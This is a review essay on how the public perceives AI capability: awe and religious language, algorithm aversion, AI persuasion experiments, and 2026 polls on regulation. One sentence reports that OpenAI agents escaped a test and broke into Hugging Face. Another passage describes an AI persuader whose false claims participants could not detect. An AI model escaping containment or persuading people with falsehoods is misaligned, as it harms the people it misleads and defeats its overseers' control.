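An experiment randomly assigned 1,371 people to read three short texts about advances in AI or three about other sciences, on roughly matching topics. For language, the AI group read about ChatGPT and the other group read about a brain area involved in producing sign language. For agriculture, the AI group read about internet-connected devices and the other group read about photosynthesis. Everyone then rated each text on seven-point scales.

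Participants found the two sets of texts about equally impressive. But the AI texts scored 1.56 points lower on their connection with laws of nature, and 0.71 points lower on religious conviction. The difference in conviction was 1.05 points among religious participants. Among non-religious participants it was 0.19, which could be due to chance.

These numbers are easy to overinterpret. Participants rated statements such as "Reading this makes me feel closer to God" rather than reporting how religious they were before and after reading. A Christian who finds photosynthesis wonderful might agree after reading about it, so the science texts could have raised the score without the AI texts lowering anyone's faith. The question about nature has a similar problem. Participants judged whether each advance was an example of discovering or applying laws of nature. Photosynthesis is obviously connected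 with those laws, and people could deny that ChatGPT is without thinking that it defies physics. Jackson and colleagues accept that being associated with laws of nature is different from being bound by them, but they avoided a more direct question because it might have suggested the idea of a godlike AI to participants.

Their other studies took place outside the laboratory. In New Zealand, people whose jobs relied more on programming were less likely to believe in God, and the same person's belief tended to weaken very slightly when their work involved more programming. The researchers used programming as a stand-in for contact with AI, and the data end in 2020, before most people had used a chatbot. At an Indonesian food factory, 238 employees reported how often they had dealt with AI in the past week. Those who had dealt with it more often were less religious a week later, even after the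 researchers accounted for how religious they were at the start. These results make a link between automation and religious decline more plausible, but neither study measured whether the workers were in awe of the technology.

People also use religious language about machines. For *Blessed by the algorithm*, Singler (2020) collected every tweet she could find containing that phrase. The best known came from Keith Coleman, a vice-president at Twitter, who had overheard a Lyft driver say that he had been blessed by the algorithm that day. Other people used the phrase when YouTube recommended their videos or Spotify picked songs they liked. Some suggested that the algorithm rewarded the virtuous, and some prayed to "the algorithm gods" before uploading a video.

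Singler found 181 such tweets between September 2014 and October 2019, or about three a month, and says the phrase is not common. By her count, 26 of them had a religious element, such as a mention of prayer or altars. Many were jokes, and people can joke about praying to YouTube with very little belief. Singler argues that jokes and metaphors can still influence what people believe, and Evolvi (2023), in *Comment by Evolvi to Singler*, agrees that the phrase gives AI a "quasi-magical character".

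The tweets end three years before ChatGPT appeared, so they cannot show how many people now treat a chatbot as a spiritual authority. People can also ask a chatbot for spiritual advice without thinking it is divine, as they do with a priest. Some groups go further, such as the Turing Church, which Singler describes as a movement that hopes people will one day build gods and use technology to resurrect the dead.

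The Lyft driver was talking about an algorithm that was nowhere near superintelligent. It matched cars with passengers, but drivers depended on it for their income and could not see how it chose between them. People can talk of blessings even with a fairly simple system if it brings them good or bad fortune for reasons they cannot see.

### Not even surprised

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, claimed in 2025 that wonders become routine. Reactions to AI's mathematical results in 2026 give his claim some support. When Aaronson told his nine-year-old son that AI had proved the Riemann hypothesis, the boy replied that he wasn't even surprised at this point. Later that month, Aaronson said he had almost forgotten a major result within days.

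Strictly, habituation means that a person's response to something weakens with repetition. The boy's reaction may not be habituation. His father suggested that perhaps only people who grew up when humans did the mathematics can be surprised when a machine does it. A child who never thought of mathematics as a human speciality has no such surprise to lose. If this is right, a society could get used to superintelligence partly through the births of people who have never known a world without it. That would take decades and would not help people who were already adults when it arrived.

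A simpler possible explanation for Aaronson's forgetfulness is that so many results were arriving that each one pushed the last out of mind. On the day of the Riemann proof he was still writing about an "age of wonders and terrors", so he was still amazed by what was happening overall.

He had also had some warning, because AI had already proved a weaker version of the hypothesis. At dinner the night before the announcement, somebody asked him whether a full proof was still several years away, and he advised against being sure. The forecasters on Metaculus could have read about the weaker proof too, but still expected a much longer wait. Gradual progress prepares people for the next step only if they follow it and take it seriously.

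One of Aaronson's readers called the proof cool but said it "ain't going to pay the bills", and asked for new medical treatments and a workable fusion reactor. He may have already been used to AI solving famous problems, or he may never have been awed because he didn't care much about prime numbers.

Calm behaviour is an even less reliable sign that people have got used to AI. A couple of days before the proof, Aaronson's wife told him that water was leaking in their house. He began to reply that many of the smartest people he knew expected the end of the known world within 12 to 18 months. She said they should still fix the leak.

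### What wears the wonder off

Sudden arrival seems to make a machine more impressive. ENIAC's parts were old, but when the public first heard of it in 1946, it was already thousands of times faster than a person. Microprocessors entered homes gradually, one appliance at a time. A company that trained a superintelligence in secret and then announced it would repeat the conditions of 1946. If it released a long series of slightly better systems instead, each would probably impress people less, even if the last was just as capable.

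Understanding how a machine works also removes some of its magic, if Tully and colleagues are right, but people can get used to a machine they do not understand. Few people could explain the chip in their blender, but they know what will happen when they press the button. The Lyft driver used his algorithm every working day, still could not tell what it would give him next, and talked about it as if it were a god. A familiar machine may seem ordinary when people can predict what it will do, even if they cannot explain how it works.

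Patients might soon find a superintelligence ordinary if it answered medical questions correctly every time, even though most people could not follow its reasoning. But it could seem magical for years if it kept doing things that nobody had expected.

Frequent use alone does not seem to make AI feel ordinary. Tully and colleagues asked 401 people how often they had used AI tools, such as image generators and writing assistants, in the previous six months. Those who had used them most tended to know less about AI, and in the other studies people who knew less found it more magical. Awe may have led them to use it. AI tools also keep changing, so regular users keep meeting new abilities before they have got used to the old ones. To find out whether the awe wears off, researchers would have to follow the same people from their first session with a system that stayed the same, and ask them repeatedly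 how they felt about it and how capable they thought it was. These should be separate questions because awe can fade while people still think a system is highly capable, as with chess players who no longer marvel at engines but know the engines would beat them.

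## Do people defer to a machine they think is smarter, or resist it?

A chess player who thinks an engine is stronger than she is will usually accept its choice of the best move. In other areas, people are less consistent. About half of American chatbot users think the chatbot is smarter than they are, but they may still overrule it. People may also copy a chatbot's answer to save effort, even if they think little of it. Researchers therefore have to give people a machine's advice and observe what they do with it.

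### Measuring how far people move

In the usual experiment, a person makes an estimate, sees some advice and then makes a final estimate. The weight of advice is the share of the distance to the advice that she moves:

(final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a man looks at a photograph and guesses that the person in it weighs 143 pounds. An adviser says 163, and the man changes his answer to 152. He has moved 9 of the 20 pounds between his guess and the adviser's, so the weight of advice is 9/20, or 0.45. It would be 0 if he had ignored the advice and 1 if he had adopted it.

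When two people are equally good at a task, averaging their estimates partly cancels out their errors, so each should usually give the other's advice a weight of 0.5. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, report that people typically give it only 0.30 to 0.35. A low weight for a machine's advice may therefore mean only that people trust themselves too much. To show algorithm aversion, researchers have to find that people give advice less weight when it comes from a machine than when the same advice comes from a person. To show algorithm appreciation, they have to find that people give the machine's advice more weight.

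### Two findings that seemed to conflict

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, had 361 people play a business school admissions officer and forecast how well past students had done, using details such as test scores and work experience. A statistical model made the same forecasts more accurately. Some participants first watched the model make 15 forecasts and saw the true result each time. Others made 15 forecasts themselves, did both, or skipped this stage. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would decide a bonus of up to $10.

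In five studies with 2,367 people in all, Dietvorst and colleagues found that people who had watched a statistical model make forecasts were less likely to choose it than people who hadn't, even if they had seen it do better than they did. The researchers concluded that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes the same mistake. For example, a driver might shrug off picking a slow route but stop trusting a satnav that picked one. The participants were right that the model made mistakes, but they should have asked whether it made fewer than they did.

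Other researchers often cite this work as proof that people distrust algorithms in general, but Logg and colleagues point out that participants who had not seen any forecasts chose the model more often than they chose a human.

In one experiment by Logg and colleagues, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph and then all received the same advice, "163 pounds". Some read that this was the average guess of earlier participants, and others that an algorithm had calculated it from such guesses. On average, people moved 30% of the way toward the advice when they thought it came from other people, and 45% when they thought it came from an algorithm. Logg and colleagues found similar results for forecasts of pop chart positions and romantic attraction. Researchers who were asked to predict the attraction result expected participants to rely less on the algorithm than on other people.

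Even the people who thought the advice came from an algorithm gave it too little weight. The advice was actually the average of 415 guesses and was only one pound too low. The man who moved from 143 to 152 would still be off by 12 pounds. In this experiment, algorithm appreciation means that people underweighted advice they thought came from an algorithm less than advice they thought came from other people.

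The preference for algorithms was weaker when people had to choose between an algorithm's estimate and their own. National security professionals who made forecasts for work also relied on the algorithm less than ordinary people did, which made their estimates less accurate. Only 70 professionals took part, but a similar problem could arise with a superintelligence, since the people with the most expertise may be the most reluctant to give up their own judgement.

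### When each reaction occurs

Qin and colleagues (2025), in *AI aversion or appreciation?*, combined 163 studies with 82,078 participants. They found that people preferred AI to humans, by an average of 0.27 standard deviations, when AI seemed more capable than people at the task and the task did not seem to need personal treatment. If one group rated an AI and another rated a human, a preference of that size would mean that a randomly chosen rating of the AI was higher than one of the human about 58 percent of the time. When either condition failed, people preferred humans by 0.50 standard deviations, and the human's rating would be higher about 64 percent of the time.

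MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) reports that people tend to favour AI for tasks such as fraud detection but resist it for others, such as therapy, job interviews and medical diagnosis. Jackson Lu, one of the researchers, says that people want a doctor or recruiter who can see them as distinct from everyone else. A patient could therefore accept that a superintelligence was the best diagnostician and still ask for a human doctor.

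According to MIT Sloan, a group of coders, rather than the participants in the original studies, rated how capable AI seemed at each task in the analysis. The analysis therefore shows that people tend to prefer AI for tasks at which the coders thought it was better, but not how a person's preference changes when they come to think more highly of AI.

Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined results from 76,142 people over two decades and found a small average aversion to AI of 0.21 standard deviations. They say this aversion is changing rapidly and often results from how researchers study it. For example, the American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice Over AI and What Policymakers Should Know* describes a meta-analysis in which people strongly preferred human advice when they had to decide whether to follow it, but rated AI advice as equally valid when they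 were bystanders. Poll respondents are all bystanders, so polls may make people look readier to defer than they are.

### People who think they know better

If people follow a machine because they think it is better than they are, those who overrate themselves should follow it too little. He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, tested this with 249 people and a set of hard logic questions, each with four options. Participants answered a question, saw an AI system's answer and could then change their own. The AI was right on four questions out of six. After six questions, participants estimated how many they had got right in the end:

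| | Underestimated their score | Estimated it correctly | Overestimated their score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers correct | 72% | 61% | 45% |
| Switched to the AI's answer after disagreeing | 50% | 53% | 32% |
| Switched when the AI was right and they were wrong | 65% | 58% | 27% |
| Kept a right answer when the AI was wrong | 67% | 41% | 27% |

Gaole He and colleagues found that people who overestimated themselves switched to the AI's answer less often and did much worse. Anyone who copied the AI every time would have got 67 percent right. The researchers conclude that overestimating oneself leads to relying too little on AI.

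But the way they formed the groups could produce much of this pattern. Imagine two women who both expect to get four questions right. One accepts the AI's correct advice and gets five, so she counts as underestimating herself. The other rejects it and gets three, so she counts as overestimating herself. They end up in different groups only because they responded differently to the advice. The last row of the table also fits this explanation better. The people who overestimated their scores were the least likely to stick to a right answer when the AI contradicted them, although overconfidence should make people good at this.

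He and colleagues also gave some participants a tutorial that showed them their mistakes. Those who had underestimated themselves then fell from 73 to 55 percent correct, while those who had overestimated themselves rose from 46 to 51 percent, a change small enough to be due to chance. The researchers suggest that people who learned they were better than they had thought began to feel superior to the AI. Regression to the mean would also pull both groups' scores towards the average, because who ended up in each group depended partly on luck on the first six questions.

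In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) had 373 people judge whether short accounts of events such as car accidents were true. Participants first saw the verdict of a lie detector, which they believed was an AI system, on a scale from certain lie to certain truth, and then gave their own verdict on the same scale. The researchers had invented the detector and made it right either 54 or 89 percent of the time. They also asked participants how they thought they compared with the detector. The more strongly participants believed they were better than it, the further they tended to move from its verdicts, with a correlation of 0.34.

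Participants compared themselves with the detector after the task, so some may have decided they were better because they had just overruled it so often. Those who used the 89 percent version rated themselves about level with it, at 5.95 on a scale from 1 (the algorithm is better) to 10 (I am better), even though Loconte and colleagues had excluded everyone who could not recall the detector's accuracy. That belief was badly wrong, because earlier research has found that ordinary people detect lies at about the rate expected by chance.

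Participants' changes made the accurate detector's scores worse. When one account was true and another was a lie, the detector scored the true one higher 90 percent of the time, while participants' final scores did so 76 percent of the time. That is still far better than people usually do alone, which suggests that participants deferred to the detector a good deal, but too little to match its accuracy.

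They also resisted some verdicts more than others. When the accurate detector called an account a lie, people moved an average of 17 points out of 100 towards believing the account. When it called an account true, they moved only 3 points towards disbelieving it. People generally assume that others are honest, and accusing someone of lying has social consequences. A person may therefore reject a machine's conclusion because she dislikes what accepting it would commit her to, whatever she thinks of the machine.

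### Wrong answers and more confidence

People can also defer too much. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Some participants could consult ChatGPT, which had hidden instructions to give the right answer to about half the puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to the rest.

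In the first experiment, with 359 people, those without ChatGPT got 46 percent of the puzzles right. Those with access got 71 percent right when ChatGPT was correct and 32 percent when it was wrong. They consulted it on slightly more than half the puzzles and accepted about 80 percent of the wrong answers it gave them. Shaw and Nave call it "cognitive surrender" when people adopt an answer without checking it.

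The 80 percent figure overstates the machine's influence, because many people would have given the same wrong answer without help. The fall from 46 to 32 percent is better evidence that the machine misled people.

Access to ChatGPT also raised people's average confidence in their answers from 65 to 77 percent, but their overall accuracy rose only from 46 to about 51 percent because ChatGPT was right about half the time. Their confidence was about 20 points too high without ChatGPT and about 26 points too high with it. In a later experiment that measured confidence after every puzzle, people were about as confident when ChatGPT had been wrong as when it had been right.

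People who trusted AI more consulted it more often and were more likely to accept its wrong answers. Those who did better on a short intelligence test were less likely to accept them. But trusting the machine was reasonable, since participants had no reason to suspect that anyone had told ChatGPT to give wrong answers, and an ordinary chatbot would have been a good guide to puzzles like these.

A third experiment, with 450 people, tested whether rewards and feedback would make people more careful. Some received 20 cents and a lottery ticket for each right answer, and learned after every puzzle whether they had got it right. They rejected 42 percent of ChatGPT's wrong answers, compared with 20 percent for everyone else, and accepted slightly more of its right ones. So they became better at telling which answers to trust, not just more suspicious. But they got only 46 percent of puzzles right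 when ChatGPT was wrong, compared with 64 percent on a puzzle they had to solve without it.

### Outargued without being told

In all these experiments, people knew that a machine was advising them and could decide how much to trust it. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, then exchanged messages with either a person or an AI system that tried to change their minds. The researchers did not tell them which it was.

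The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the policies, prepared for about eight hours each and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Compared with a chat unrelated to politics, the AI moved people by about 13 points and the debaters by 8.3. Professional canvassers did slightly worse than the debaters. In a separate test, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised donations by an average of 21 pence, compared with 7 for the canvassers.

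Forty-three of the debaters came back for eight hours of coaching, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place. Their results rose by only one point, which could be chance, whereas Go professionals improved after superhuman programs arrived.

The AI won mainly by saying more. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to human length and speed, it made about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters. Its advantage was in speed and knowledge, which does not require ideas that people could not follow.

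The people the AI persuaded noticed the quality of its arguments. When it had to write short, slow messages, people rated its arguments about 12 points weaker out of 100 and said they had learned less. In the donation test, they rated its arguments as stronger than the canvassers'. Some probably guessed from the speed that their partner was an AI, but the researchers never asked, because many people took part several times and the question could have affected later conversations.

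But people can notice a strong argument without noticing that they are outmatched. Losing an argument may feel like learning something, unlike losing to a chess engine, where the player can see the position getting worse. Participants could hardly tell when their partner's claims were false. The share of false claims correlated only 0.05 with participants' sense that the partner had lied or made things up, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones.

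Telling people they were talking to a machine might not have made them harder to persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues note that labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive in earlier research. The AI's effect did fade, from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, and by then the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. However, these were single conversations of about 14 minutes, and many people now talk to chatbots every day.

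### When it helps to think the machine is smarter

Believing that a machine is smarter generally improves a decision if the machine really is better at the task. On average, people in the logic experiment and those with the more accurate lie detector would have done better by copying the machine every time. Copying the less accurate detector would not have helped, because it was barely better than guessing. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, people would have scored about 50 percent by copying ChatGPT, so they needed to know when it was wrong, and they could not work that out from a general opinion of its intelligence. Feedback on each answer helped because it showed them how well the machine was doing on those particular puzzles.

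Overrating a machine even slightly can do harm if it makes people stop checking its work. In Qi and Wang's mathematical model, a better machine can then produce worse results than a weaker one. One worker in the model wrongly thought her AI would get half her projects right, so she did no checking, and only 29 projects succeeded in 100 hours. If she had used a weaker AI that got 20 percent right by itself, and had thought it got 36 percent right, she would have spent about 27 minutes checking each project, and about 34 would have succeeded in the same time.

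Underrating the machine does not have this effect in the model. A worker who doubts the AI spends too long checking its work, so she gains less from each improvement, but she still gains. It is therefore safer to underrate a machine that is often wrong than to overrate it. This changes as the machine improves. If the machine is right 99 percent of the time and a doctor who overrules it is right 60 percent of the time, overruling it at random in one case out of five raises mistakes from 1 to about 9 per 100 cases.

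All of this assumes that the machine is trying to give the right answer. The AI in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments was trying to persuade people of positions the researchers had assigned it. A voter who learned that she had been talking to a better arguer than a world debating champion would have good reason to trust her new opinion less, because such an arguer can make a weak case sound strong. But a patient would have good reason to trust a diagnosis more if her doctor had used an equally capable system to reach it.

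## Does believing AI is more capable change what the public wants done?

People can choose whether to take a chatbot's advice, but it takes a government to stop a company from building a superintelligence. Voters' views on what their government should do depend on more than how capable they think AI is. A woman who expects AI to outdo her at everything might want a ban because she is afraid of it, or oppose one because she hopes for new medicines. Her neighbour might want strict rules because he thinks AI is stupid and doesn't want it deciding whether he gets a loan.

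### Six polls in one month

At least six pollsters asked Americans about the dangers of AI in September 2026. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, reports that 38 percent were very concerned and 35 percent somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) describes a Politico poll of more than 2,000 adults from earlier that month. About two-thirds saw at least a "moderate" chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity, and 17 percent were "almost certain" that it could. Both questions were about what AI could do, so a person might agree and still think a disaster unlikely.

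CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported on 18 September that more people wanted to slow AI down than to stop it. Quinnipiac found the same when it offered four options. Thirty percent said companies should "stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated", while 47 percent said they should slow down. In Politico's poll, 48 percent agreed that AI was now advanced enough to justify pausing development. The alternative Landymore mentions is to keep building AI for its benefits, so some people who preferred a slowdown may have chosen the pause.

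Agreement on safety checks was much wider. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86 percent supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9 percent opposed it. In a survey of 2,140 adults by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC on 24–28 September, with a margin of error of 2.9 points, about eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many said the same of protecting workers (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

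Only one of the six polls, by the public affairs firm Bryson Gillette, asked directly about superintelligence. It surveyed 1,000 registered voters at the end of September and defined superintelligent AI as smarter than humans at nearly everything, including scientific research, strategy and persuasion. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 58 percent opposed companies building it and 61 percent thought humans would keep little or no control over it. The firm has links with campaigners, and its survey of a year earlier, *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), appeared on the website of the Future of Life Institute, which wants to prohibit superintelligence.

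Opposition to AI doesn't seem to have grown a great deal since 2023, as it should have if people wanted more limits whenever AI improved. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (2024) reports that 63 percent of Americans already supported a ban on smarter-than-human AI in 2023, when the systems were far weaker. The two questions differ, and a ban is a stronger measure than disapproving of what companies build, so the figures don't show that opposition fell, but they don't suggest a large rise either.

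### Warnings or new abilities?

*Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (YouGov, 2026) describes a poll that YouGov and The Economist ran on 18–21 September. Concern may have risen at that time because people who build AI had started to say publicly that it might kill everyone, or because AI had become visibly more powerful.

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic about a week before Politico published its results, gave the first warning. Landymore reports that he accused the company of "gambling with our lives" and said that people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all". *AISN #81*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, adds that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10 percent, though he considered current models low-risk.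 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then called on the leading companies to slow down together, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk backed him.

There was also news about what AI could do. OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem that same month. In July, its agents had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models.

The timing fits the warnings somewhat better. The break-in was two months old by mid-September, and few people follow work on the equations of fluid flow. Quinnipiac also mentioned recent warnings about rogue AI agents when it introduced its results. But the two explanations overlap, because when the people building AI warn about it, the public also learns that they think it is powerful.

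It is also unclear how much opinion changed. Pollsters ask about whatever is in the news, and a question about human survival can't show a rise without an earlier result to compare. Answers to questions that pollsters had asked before changed little. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63 percent held that view in February. YouGov (2026) found 71 percent in early May, and AP-NORC found 64 percent in late September. Pew let people say they weren't sure, and 16 percent did, whereas nearly everyone in the AP-NORC poll chose one of three answers about the pace. Among people who gave an opinion, the share who thought AI was moving too fast was 75 percent in February and 65 percent in September.

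Opinion about everyday harm hardly moved either. In March, 55 percent told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, and in September 53 percent did. Bloomberg Law's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports that the March figure was 11 points higher than a year before, so people had turned against AI on this question well before Coxon resigned. If concern did jump in September, it was probably concern about catastrophe.

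Democrats and Republicans may have moved apart on AI. At the end of May, YouGov found that 71 percent of Democrats and 66 percent of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. In AP-NORC's September poll, the figures were about three-quarters of Democrats and only about half of Republicans. The pollsters used different methods, which could account for some of the change. But between the two polls, Donald Trump spoke out against a slowdown, arguing that China would gain an advantage. If Republicans did become less worried while AI was improving, they were more likely following Trump than changing their minds about how capable AI is.

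All six polls came before OpenAI released its 722 mathematics papers in October and the Riemann hypothesis was proved in November, so they can't show how the public reacted to those results.

### Trust, misuse and jobs

People may want limits on AI for reasons that have little to do with how capable it is, such as distrust of the people in charge of it. Quinnipiac found that 74 percent of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Yet only 26 percent in Politico's poll thought AI leaders' warnings of extinction were a marketing stunt. People can hold both opinions, because AI leaders are more believable when they say their own product is dangerous than when they say it is safe.

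*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), by Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, examined support for AI restrictions using a 2023 survey of 1,099 Americans. People who saw more risk in AI and people who trusted the government were more likely to support slowing AI down or banning its most advanced forms. People who trusted AI companies were less likely to support restrictions. Two people who rate AI's abilities equally highly could therefore want opposite policies if one trusts AI companies and the other trusts the government.

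The Annenberg Public Policy Center found in summer 2026 that 65 percent of Americans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. But the University of Georgia's *Pew Study Finds Americans Fear AI's Societal Impact* reports that 67 percent had little or no confidence that the government could regulate it.

Another reason is fear of how other people will use AI. When Quinnipiac asked people which worried them more, 52 percent chose humans using AI to do harm and 33 percent chose AI agents acting by themselves. A terrorist with a very capable AI is more dangerous than one with a weak AI, so people who fear misuse have reason to worry as AI improves. But they are imagining a machine that does what its user wants, so they need not think it is beyond anyone's understanding or control.

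Worries about jobs depend even less on a large perceived gap. *When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025) reports that 41 percent of 1,026 Swedish adults surveyed in 2024 expected AI to lead to mass unemployment, but only 28 percent expected artificial general intelligence. At least one respondent in eight therefore expected mass unemployment from machines without the full range of human abilities. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver whom Ortutay and Sanders interviewed, imagines self-driving trucks running day and night, and such trucks could take his job even if driving were the only thing they did better than he does.

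Tully and colleagues found that people who knew less about AI were more afraid of it, although they thought it less capable. A politician who took rising fear in the polls as a sign that voters had noticed AI improving could therefore be wrong.

### Seven countries

Many people outside the United States also want caution. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. They showed each person pairs of imaginary regulations and asked which was better. The regulations varied at random in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether they were national or international.

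People chose regulations that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first, or roughly 56 percent of the time against 44. The other two features made about a quarter as much difference. The preference for safety was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States and modest in India. Chinese respondents were among the strongest supporters of regulation in general, but their preference for safety was small enough to be due to chance, so wanting rules for AI evidently doesn't always mean wanting it to develop cautiously.

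The preference for safety was stronger among people who thought AI was risky, who found its effects on society unpredictable and who expected it to affect them personally. Left-wing and right-wing respondents hardly differed. But Lundgren and Tallberg randomised the regulations, not people's opinions of AI, so the survey can't show that those opinions caused the preference. A cautious person might both see more risks and prefer safer rules, without either opinion causing the other. People can also find AI's effects on society unpredictable without finding the machines themselves unpredictable. For example, someone could know how a self-driving truck will behave but not what will happen to truck drivers.

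Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. They found widespread pessimism about jobs and substantial demand for government action, even though respondents knew little about AI. This further suggests that people can want limits on AI without having much of an opinion about what it can do.

### Telling people that AI is coming soon

Researchers can test whether beliefs about AI change what people want by randomly assigning people to receive different information. Few have done this for AI's abilities, and they have found small or no effects on policy views.

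The most relevant experiment is by the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang, who surveyed 2,440 American adults in March 2024 (UC Merced, *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*, 2025). Three groups read that experts expected AI to be able to replace workers in many professions, from software engineers to nurses, in 2026, 2030 or 2060, depending on the group. A fourth group read no forecast.

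In UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), reading any of the forecasts made people somewhat more concerned about unemployment but didn't change their support for retraining, limits on automation or a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone). Earlier dates were no more alarming than later ones. Only the 2060 forecast clearly increased worry about losing one's job, perhaps because people found it more believable. The paper notes that other research has also found that making a risk feel closer does not necessarily increase support for policies against it.

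These results are a limited guide to how people would respond to superintelligence. Menon and Zhang asked about policies for workers, and people might respond differently to questions about a threat to human survival. Participants also read only a short text, two and a half years before the warnings of September 2026. A person who dismisses a forecast in a survey might take it seriously after hearing it from several people who build AI, or after a machine has done part of her job.

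Studies of attempts to persuade people report much larger changes. In a pilot study by the advocate Noah Wilson, 56 percent of people who read a three-minute article about superintelligence said it had made them moderately or much more supportive of federal regulation. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard book talk about the danger of extinction raised its median estimate of the risk from unimpeded AI development from 50 to 70 percent. But neither study had a comparison group. Readers may say an article changed their minds because they can tell it was meant to, and people who go to a talk about extinction are not typical voters.

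Better evidence may soon come from *Beliefs about AI Exposure and the Demand for Redistribution* (Okubo and Wagner, 2026), a registered experiment in Japan that gives some people information about how many jobs AI could affect. The researchers plan to question the same people again in early 2027 to see whether any change lasts.

### An assistant that acts for itself

A superintelligence might frighten people because it was clever, acted by itself or seemed to be alive. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2025) separated the last two possibilities in four experiments with 2,702 Americans. Participants read about Corion, an imaginary assistant that did calculations, solved problems, searched for information and wrote summaries. Some read that Corion had autonomy, meaning that it set its own goals and acted independently. In this version,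 a cool breeze led Corion to turn itself on and read about wind instead of doing its calculations. Others read that Corion had sentience, the capacity to sense and feel, and that it felt intense pleasure at the breeze.

Autonomy made AI seem more threatening. In the first experiment, people who read about an autonomous version of Corion rated AI about half a point more harmful on a seven-point scale than people who read about a version that could not act alone. The effect also appeared in the other two experiments that varied autonomy, though it was much smaller in the largest one. Sentience made AI seem more threatening in only one of three experiments. Because Corion's basic job was the same in every version, people seem to have become more afraid of AI without being told that it was better at that job.

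Sentience affected moral concern more than autonomy did. Pauketat and colleagues measured moral concern by asking how much people agreed with statements such as "Robots/AIs deserve to be treated with respect". The difference was small in the biggest experiment, with 1,451 people, where sentience raised agreement by about 0.28 standard deviations and autonomy by about 0.24. People may have assumed that a machine that acts for itself also feels something, since they rated the autonomous Corion as more sentient.

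Describing AI as autonomous or sentient did not reliably change support for banning advanced AI. Autonomy had no clear effect in any experiment. Sentience increased support in one experiment, reduced it in the next and made no difference in the last.

The descriptions may have been too mild to change support for bans. People who thought AI was harmful were much more likely to support bans, with correlations of about 0.5, but in the first experiment autonomy raised perceived harm by only 0.28 standard deviations. Even if the whole correlation came from perceived harm causing support for bans, support should have risen by only about half as much, or 0.14. The measured rise was 0.12, which is too small to distinguish from zero with 254 participants. A real machine that ignored its instructions might frighten people far more than a written description, and could change what they want done.

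### More limits or more resignation

People who think AI will soon be far more capable than they are may demand limits while limits are still possible, or they may decide that nothing they do will matter. Theusch seems to hold the second view. "I really don't have anything I can do to control it," he told the Associated Press.

More fear can lead to less action, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 10 percent chance of an AI disaster and a 50 percent chance that a new law would prevent it. She would then expect the law to reduce the risk by five percentage points. After learning that AI is much more capable than she thought, she raises the chance of disaster to 30 percent. But she also decides that such a capable machine would evade most laws, and gives this one only a 10 percent chance of working. She now expects the law to reduce the risk by three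 points, so she has less reason to campaign for it even though she thinks disaster is three times as likely. If she had still given the law a 50 percent chance of working, she would have expected it to reduce the risk by 15 points, and would have had three times as much reason to campaign as she did at first.

Whether people expect a law on superintelligence to work should depend on whom it restrains. A law against building a superintelligence has to control a company's managers, who are no cleverer than other people, while a law about how a superintelligence may behave has to control the machine itself. Resignation therefore makes more sense after a superintelligence exists than before. The voters in Bryson Gillette's survey, most of whom opposed building superintelligence and expected people to have little control over it, could consistently support the first kind of law and despair of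 the second.

So far, there is more evidence that people want AI regulated than that they have given up. 86 percent of respondents supported independent safety standards, which people who had given up would have little reason to do. But saying yes to a pollster takes no effort, and people can support a law they never expect to see passed.

A small perceived gap can also either raise or lower public support for action. Someone who judges AI by a glitchy chatbot may see no need to prepare for a superintelligence, and may change her mind too late to stop one. In Politico's poll, 22 percent thought AI posed a very small risk to humanity or none, though some of them may have thought AI was powerful but well controlled.

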